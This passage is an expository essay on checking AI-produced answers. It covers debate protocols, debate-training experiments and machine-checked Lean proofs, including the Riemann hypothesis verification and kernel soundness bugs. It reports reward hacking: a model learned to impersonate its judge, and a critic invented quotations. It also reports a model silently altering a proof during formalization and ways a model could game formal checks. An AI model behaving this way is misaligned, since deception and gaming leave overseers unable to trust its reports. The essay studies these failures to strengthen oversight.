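Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. He states probabilities for Alice's subclaims, and Alice has to show where he is wrong. At the start, Alice says whether the main claim is true and Bob gives it a probability. She earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

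1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim, p, is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims, with an agreed rule for working out the claim's truth from theirs.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns these into a 1 or a 0 for the claim. If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus p. If she said "too high", she receives p minus the result. Bob receives the opposite amount.
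5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round, where p is the probability Bob has just given it.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. The payments grow by a constant factor each round, so that an honest Alice can recover earlier losses once Bob's errors are exposed.

In the example of the 300-digit number, Bob gives primality a probability of 0. He doesn't know which of the ten ranges contains a factor, so he gives each a 0.9 chance of being clear, with exactly one not clear. These probabilities are consistent with his 0 for primality. If Alice picks a range and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, as long as his probabilities contain no error that Alice can detect.

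The theorem requires Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the answer to the main claim has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Reversing the majority requires errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. If a proof needs all of its 100 steps, one error in a random step makes it invalid, even though each step has only a 1% chance of containing that error, so ρ is 100.

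For a debate of depth d, the July 2026 version of the paper, which corrects the original theorem, proves two things:

- **Completeness:** if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. (If these conditions fail for a small share of questions, so may the guarantee.)
- **Soundness:** for any Alice, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly. The margin η can be as small as one likes, but Bob needs more computation to make it smaller.

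With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice can earn an average of at least 1/256, or 0.0039, if she is always right, but at most 0.0031 plus the margin if she is right 80% of the time. Training on this payoff should therefore favor correct answers.

The guarantee holds on average, so an overseer can't use it to determine whether one particular answer is right. The bound on Bob's computation grows eightfold with every extra subclaim in a round, so Alice can use only a few per round. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, so training has to find him some other way.

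Completeness requires stability, although soundness doesn't. Suppose the 300-digit number is prime and Bob wrongly insists that it is composite. He can assign probability 0.1 to a factor lying in each of ten ranges, then 0.01 to each of a hundred ranges, and so on. By the time a human checks a single possible factor, Bob's probability is wrong by a negligible amount, and Alice has gained almost nothing. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims even when both debaters know they are true.

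This restriction is severe in mathematics, because most proofs need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for machine-checked proofs of mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. A second, separate 100-step proof of the same theorem wouldn't help, because the definition allows correlated errors. If one random step in each proof were wrong at the same time, both proofs would fail, so ρ would still be 100.

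*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of the other limitations. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob either challenges one or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. If she says that two-thirds of the studies support a claim when there is really no majority, at least a quarter of the studies she cites don't support it, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie by challenging one at random. If she instead relies on 50 studies out of 99, a single error could reverse the result, so Bob objects to the argument itself.

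In general, Bob's chance of choosing a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ per round. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, his chance of catching a false claim is at least 1 in 64 per debate, so 300 debates give him a 99% chance of catching it. If each claim had 99 subclaims, an exhaustive check would require almost a million judgments. Unlike the earlier theorem, this one holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does.

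Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as a black box. The sum-check protocol can verify a claim that depends on every one of 2^100 cases because it exploits the structure of polynomials. As far as anyone knows, human judgments about a page of topology have no such structure.

### Experiments with debate

In the theorems, the judge's answers define the truth, but real judges make mistakes that debaters can exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in training. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on contest-style mathematics, rewarding it when a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted its answer. They did not give the judge the correct answer.

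Without an opponent, the model soon learned to deceive the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. When the model also trained as a critic of its own solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy didn't collapse. The best accuracies were:

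| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers supplied | 77.3% |

In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favored long critiques, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. It also learned to attack correct solutions, even when instructed to confirm them. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution, but letting the solver reply made the verdicts more accurate.

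The judge in these experiments decided only whether the final answer was correct, so the results are little evidence of whether debate exposes gaps in a proof. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which tested code and logic problems, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Studies with human judges have so far used topics other than logic and mathematics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. It didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4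 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate improved people's accuracy, by about 7 percentage points on claims about COVID-19, but in this study AI judges playing human characters were more accurate than the people, at 78.5% against 70.1%. Neither study would justify much confidence in a verdict. If a judge is right 58% of the time whichever side is correct, an overseer who starts with a credence of 0.5 should move only to 0.58 after the verdict.

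Another approach is to train a model to give answers that are easier to check. For example, a model that gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 can add that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. Anyone can confirm that 21 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that every common divisor divides 21, so none is larger. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes "self-proving" models, which are trained to convince a fixed verifier of this kind. The verifier's protection against false answers holds for every prover, but the model's success rate at proving correct answers is an average over the questions it is given.

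Few subjects have such convenient certificates. For ordinary written solutions, researchers have trained models against a weaker verifier, and in a 2024 experiment this also helped human readers who were short of time. But the training can make the solutions less accurate, and this loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. The rewritten solutions looked clearer and were no less accurate, but the experiment didn't measure whether people found more errors in them.

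## Proofs checked by machine, and the doubt that remains

A long proof can fail at any step, so the surest way to test it is to check every step. People can't do this for millions of steps, but a program called a proof assistant can, if someone writes the proof in a language with exact rules. Writing such a proof used to take years. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem that Claude had written in 11 days. An overseer can now reasonably ask for a formal proof along with a model's answer, but it still has to decide how much doubt to keep.

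### Statements, terms and the kernel

In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, a statement is a type, or kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, called a proof term. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) compares a number ρ, which can have the type "real number", with a proof that ρ is less than 1, which has the type "ρ < 1".

Suppose a is a proof of A, and f is a proof of "if A, then B". In Lean, f is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so f(a) is a proof of B. The kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that f takes objects of type A and returns objects of type B, and that a has type A. This check is the same whatever A and B are about. The proof of a hard theorem combines millions of steps like this one.

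Mathematicians usually build proof terms with "tactics", commands that fill in part of a proof, and a language model may build one by trial and error. The kernel checks only the finished term, so the overseer doesn't have to trust the tactics or the model.

Lean has three standard axioms. Roughly, they are that statements which imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element of any nonempty type, and that one can treat equivalent objects as equal. Hales cites a 1997 result that ordinary set theory translates into a type theory like Lean's, and back again if one adds some assumptions about very large sets. A Lean file may also contain "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, which Lean lists as an extra axiom for any theorem that depends on it.

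Most proofs draw on Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that the theorems require no extra trust because the kernel has checked each one. An overseer must still trust the definitions, which can be wrong, as in the early formal proof whose definition allowed no primes.

A formal theorem can also have conditions that a hurried reader misses. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes submitting a paper that argued that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer doubted the argument and suggested formalizing it. One step needed certain polynomials never to take square values, but the paper had shown only that they were not squares of other polynomials. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet it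 equals 1, a square, when t = 0. Lean accepted only the conditional theorem that no such magic square exists *if* the missing claim holds. An overseer who knew only that Lean had accepted the file might have thought the problem was solved.

### Four questions about Lean code

In November 2026 the number theorist Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing a theorem on the strength of AI-written Lean code. They appeared on his blog, in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and the Lean community soon applied them in this form:

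1. Is the formal statement correct?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process every file without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement doesn't have to be true to make sense.

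Someone would eventually notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous. For example, if someone had added the condition that c is smaller than a, the statement would be true and its proof would take one line.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, written with Claude. The note did not contain the proof. Fukui reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. Nobody had a written argument to referee, so confidence in the result depended entirely on the code.

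The first of Buzzard's questions already had an answer. Alpöge had proved Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which experts had written and examined years earlier. In that version, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library supplies one. Buzzard and the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg noticed that if this arbitrary value had been 0, an early version of the statement would have been false. Two others then proved that the value is about −0.98, and the current version leaves out s = 1. Because this scrutiny came before the proof, Alpöge and Claude could not have shaped the statement to suit the proof.

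The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran most of the other checks within hours. By that evening, the results in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, included these:

| Check | Result | Possible error it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | Missing files, or steps that don't work |
| List the axioms behind the theorem | Only the standard three | A placeholder, or an axiom that assumed the result |
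| Compare the Mathlib files with the official ones | Identical | A doctored definition in the library |
| Replay every module through Lean's kernel | All accepted | A theorem inserted without a kernel check |
| Run nanoda, a checker by another author in another language | Accepted | A bug found only in Lean's kernel |
| Run con-leche, a checker with its own proof of soundness | Accepted | A false proof that exploits a flaw in Lean's logic |
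| Compare the theorem with a separate copy of Mathlib's statement | Match | A lookalike of the Riemann hypothesis |

Another checker, lean4lean, hit its limit on computing steps in five modules, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The version of con-leche that came with Lean returned no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version. When a checker returns no verdict, it hasn't found an error, but an overseer shouldn't count the result as a pass.

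The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying that the hypothesis, which is now a theorem, had been correctly stated and proved. By then dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported proof, and several checkers had accepted it. Any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with the checkers, because the export contains only the proof and cannot run as a program.

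These checks are much better evidence than seven favorable readings of a manuscript would be, because readers tend to miss the same mistakes, while most of these checks removed a kind of error the others could have missed.

Someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function doesn't have to rely on it. Others had already formalized proofs that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to certain inequalities about the divisors of whole numbers. Fukui reports that Sutherland connected the new theorem to these inequalities, which are much easier to state.

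Repeating the checks soon required little computing power. A rewritten proof appeared on November 25 with 112,827 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. Molnár (2026), in *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, ran the full set of checks on it in under four hours on eight processor cores of one workstation, and all seven checker runs accepted the proof. An overseer with a good computer can therefore repeat the checks.

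### A condition that is always true

One critic, J. L. Nielsen, argued that the release contained no proof. One condition in the code is supposed to express a geometric property, but the code defines it as simply "true". Nielsen therefore concluded that the theorem was a tautology.

For *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) rebuilt the library, which took 52 hours, and confirmed the observation but not the conclusion. A trivially true condition doesn't weaken a theorem, because "if true, then P" is equivalent to P. A *false* condition would have been a serious problem, because "if false, then P" holds for any P. In any case, the final theorem has no conditions. Schiller also traced the 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items on which it depends, and found no step that extracted information from the trivial condition.

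Nielsen also objected that the code defines some quantities to be exactly what the proof needs. Mathematicians routinely do this. To prove that 2xy ≤ x² + y², one can define H as (x² + y²)/2. Then xy ≤ H, because (x − y)² is never negative, and H ≤ (x² + y²)/2. The proof is valid even though the second inequality is true by definition.

Nielsen's observation is still useful to anyone reading the code to learn why the theorem is true, because the names of the code's parts can be misleading.

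### When the kernel is wrong

Four months before the Riemann proof, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof on July 25. It was written with help from AI and contained no placeholders. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which one can derive any statement. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

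De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check part of certain definitions that contain a type nested inside another. The error was in the program, not in the logic it implements. Nanoda did check that part, but the copy that accepted the "disproof" was a week old and still had an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed. The false proof was built to exploit both bugs. Kumar can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

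As with graders, a second checker's acceptance of a proof adds the most evidence when its errors are independent of the first checker's. But a model searching for a file that both accept needs only one bug in each that the same file can exploit, so the overseer should use more than two checkers and keep them up to date.

The logician Lawrence Paulson (2026) drew a harsher lesson in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, arguing that Lean's kernel does too much. Older systems such as HOL Light build complicated types from a few simple principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a false theorem. He also knew of no case in which a separate checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers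 Paulson, although people were deliberately looking for those bugs, and no mathematician had relied on a theorem that depended on them.

A better remedy is a checker with a proof that it works. One example is con-leche, whose development Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche*. Claude wrote the program and its soundness proof under Breitner's supervision. The proof interprets types as sets and terms as their members. "False" corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of "False". De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

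Some doubts remain about con-leche too. Its soundness proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as nearly all of mathematics does. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is a little circular. But a false theorem would get through only if the kernel had accepted a bad soundness proof and con-leche also had a bug that the theorem happened to exploit. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program might also contain errors. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, found an error of roughly this kind, outside the kernel, in the version of Lean that Alpöge used. For this reason Breitner also produced con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language.

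DeMillo and Lipton (2026) think in *The Industrialization of Noise* that this regress never ends. Whoever trusts the kernel must also trust the compiler that built it, the operating system, and so on. They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", where one false lemma in a shared library could let people prove anything.

The regress is a good argument against certainty, which an overseer doesn't need. Checkers written in different languages and run on different machines share few parts, so when they agree, each removes some of the doubt about the others. A false lemma is also easier to find in a library than in a journal. It could only have got past the kernel through a bug, and once the bug is fixed, anyone can run the new kernel over the whole library and see what fails.

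### Proofs of the wrong statement

Misformalisation is a more common danger than a kernel bug. In October 2026, a collection of open problems called Formal Conjectures contained 3,604 Lean statements. Its maintainers had by then accepted 511 corrections to statements that didn't match their intended meaning, about one for every seven statements.

Careful experts make such mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing formal statements of the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal. After they had reviewed each statement in depth, AI models found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases the mistake was in the published paper, which had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. For example, one paper's upper bound contained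 a logarithm that becomes 0 in the smallest case. Browning and colleagues fixed everything before release, and nobody has found another misformalisation since.

A proof that an overseer receives is more likely to be of a misstated theorem than these rates suggest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection has 100 open problems, of which 80 are stated correctly, ten are false by mistake and ten are far too easy by mistake. A model proves one of the 80 correctly stated problems and all ten of the easy ones. Only one of its 11 formal proofs solves the intended problem, although 80% of the statements were correct. That share falls further as the correctly stated problems get harder. Most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to Erdős's problems likewise missed the intended question.

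The number of definitions behind a statement also matters. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line using Mathlib, but according to Buzzard's post, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list.

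Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that this statement is right. If the definitions had left a group off the list, the classification would be false and nobody could have proved it. The proof is weaker evidence against definitions that are too broad, because a "list" defined to include every finite simple group would be complete but would make the theorem worthless.

A model can also exploit a badly posed question to pass a check. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool that compares a proved theorem with a trusted statement, comes with a warning about fill-in-the-blank questions. Suppose an overseer asks a model to complete and prove the sentence "The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if ___", expecting "true" or "false". The model could write "the Riemann hypothesis is true" and prove the result in one step.

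Readers can assume that the code proves more than it does, even when nobody has misstated anything. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. An overseer who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "the main theorem has a formal proof" would have been wrong for about 13% of these theorems.

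### A correct theorem with a different argument

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The manuscript has 166 pages, and *From Solvers to Research* reports that formalizing and checking the result in Lean took a further 17 hours. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the manuscript with the Lean formalization and found that they don't match.

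One lemma in the manuscript controls the first m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, because it sums a different series. This makes the formal lemma weaker, but still strong enough for the main result. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but they object that it doesn't verify the written proof. They don't claim that the manuscript is wrong.

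They give a simple example of how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. Asked to write "this argument" in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A person who saw only that Lean had accepted it might have gone on believing the bad proof.

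Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because working out what ambiguous prose means is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and comparing one lemma with one formal statement can still be quick. ChatGPT found the mismatch in the derivatives in less than four minutes.

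The mismatch doesn't matter if the overseer needs only the main theorem, since the formal proof is enough for that. If the overseer wants to use the lemma with m + 4 derivatives in its own calculation, the formal proof doesn't help, and someone must check that page of the manuscript.

### Correct but not understood

In 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which they read, criticize and simplify the proof and use it elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton now say that an unreadable formal proof bypasses this process and conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified".

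DeMillo and Lipton point to Leonhard Euler's formula that, for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. But the result is 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Mathematicians argued for about a hundred years before they worked out which solids the formula applies to. DeMillo and Lipton fear that people won't have such arguments about proofs that nobody reads.

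De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, hold that people should be able to understand and share a proof, so that a reader has reasons to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. A reader who reruns the Riemann checks doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result, but gains no insight into why the zeros of the zeta function lie where they do.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also wants more than a correct proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, calls the announcement historic but expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute has neither awarded nor refused the prize. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui objects that the rules date from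 a time when acceptance had to build slowly because nobody could check correctness directly. The institute concedes that verification was less developed then, but says the principles behind the rules were always about understanding as well as correctness. Neither side doubts that the proof is correct, but they disagree about what the prize is for.

Mathematicians may also come to understand why a theorem is true after they have accepted its proof. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) gives the example of the four color theorem. Mathematicians accepted the computer proof and kept looking for one that explains why four colors are enough. People have already begun similar work on the Riemann hypothesis. Fukui mentions a 265-page guide that reduces the proof's central inequality to 13 claims, which the guide doesn't prove, and a proposal for a large public collaboration to write a proof that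 people can read. They can start from a theorem they know to be true, which puts them in an easier position than someone reading a manuscript that may be wrong.

For an overseer, understanding a proof is mostly separate from assigning credence to its result. Understanding can affect credence in the formal statement, because people who work with a definition tend to find its faults. But it can do little to raise a credence that the checks have already brought close to 1.

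Knowing only that a proof has been verified can also be very useful. In the 1970s Gary Miller showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the test now called Miller–Rabin can determine whether a number is prime without using random numbers. Eric Bach later proved, on the same assumption, that every odd composite number n has a witness (a number that reveals n is composite) below 2(ln n)², which is less than a million for a 300-digit number. Alpöge's release also proves the version of the hypothesis that this requires. An overseer can therefore test a 300-digit number against every possible witness up to that limit and conclude that it is prime if it passes them all, without understanding any of the 17 million lines. But knowing that the proof is verified barely helps the overseer judge whether the same method would settle a related conjecture. For that, it will have to wait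 for the people who are trying to read the proof.
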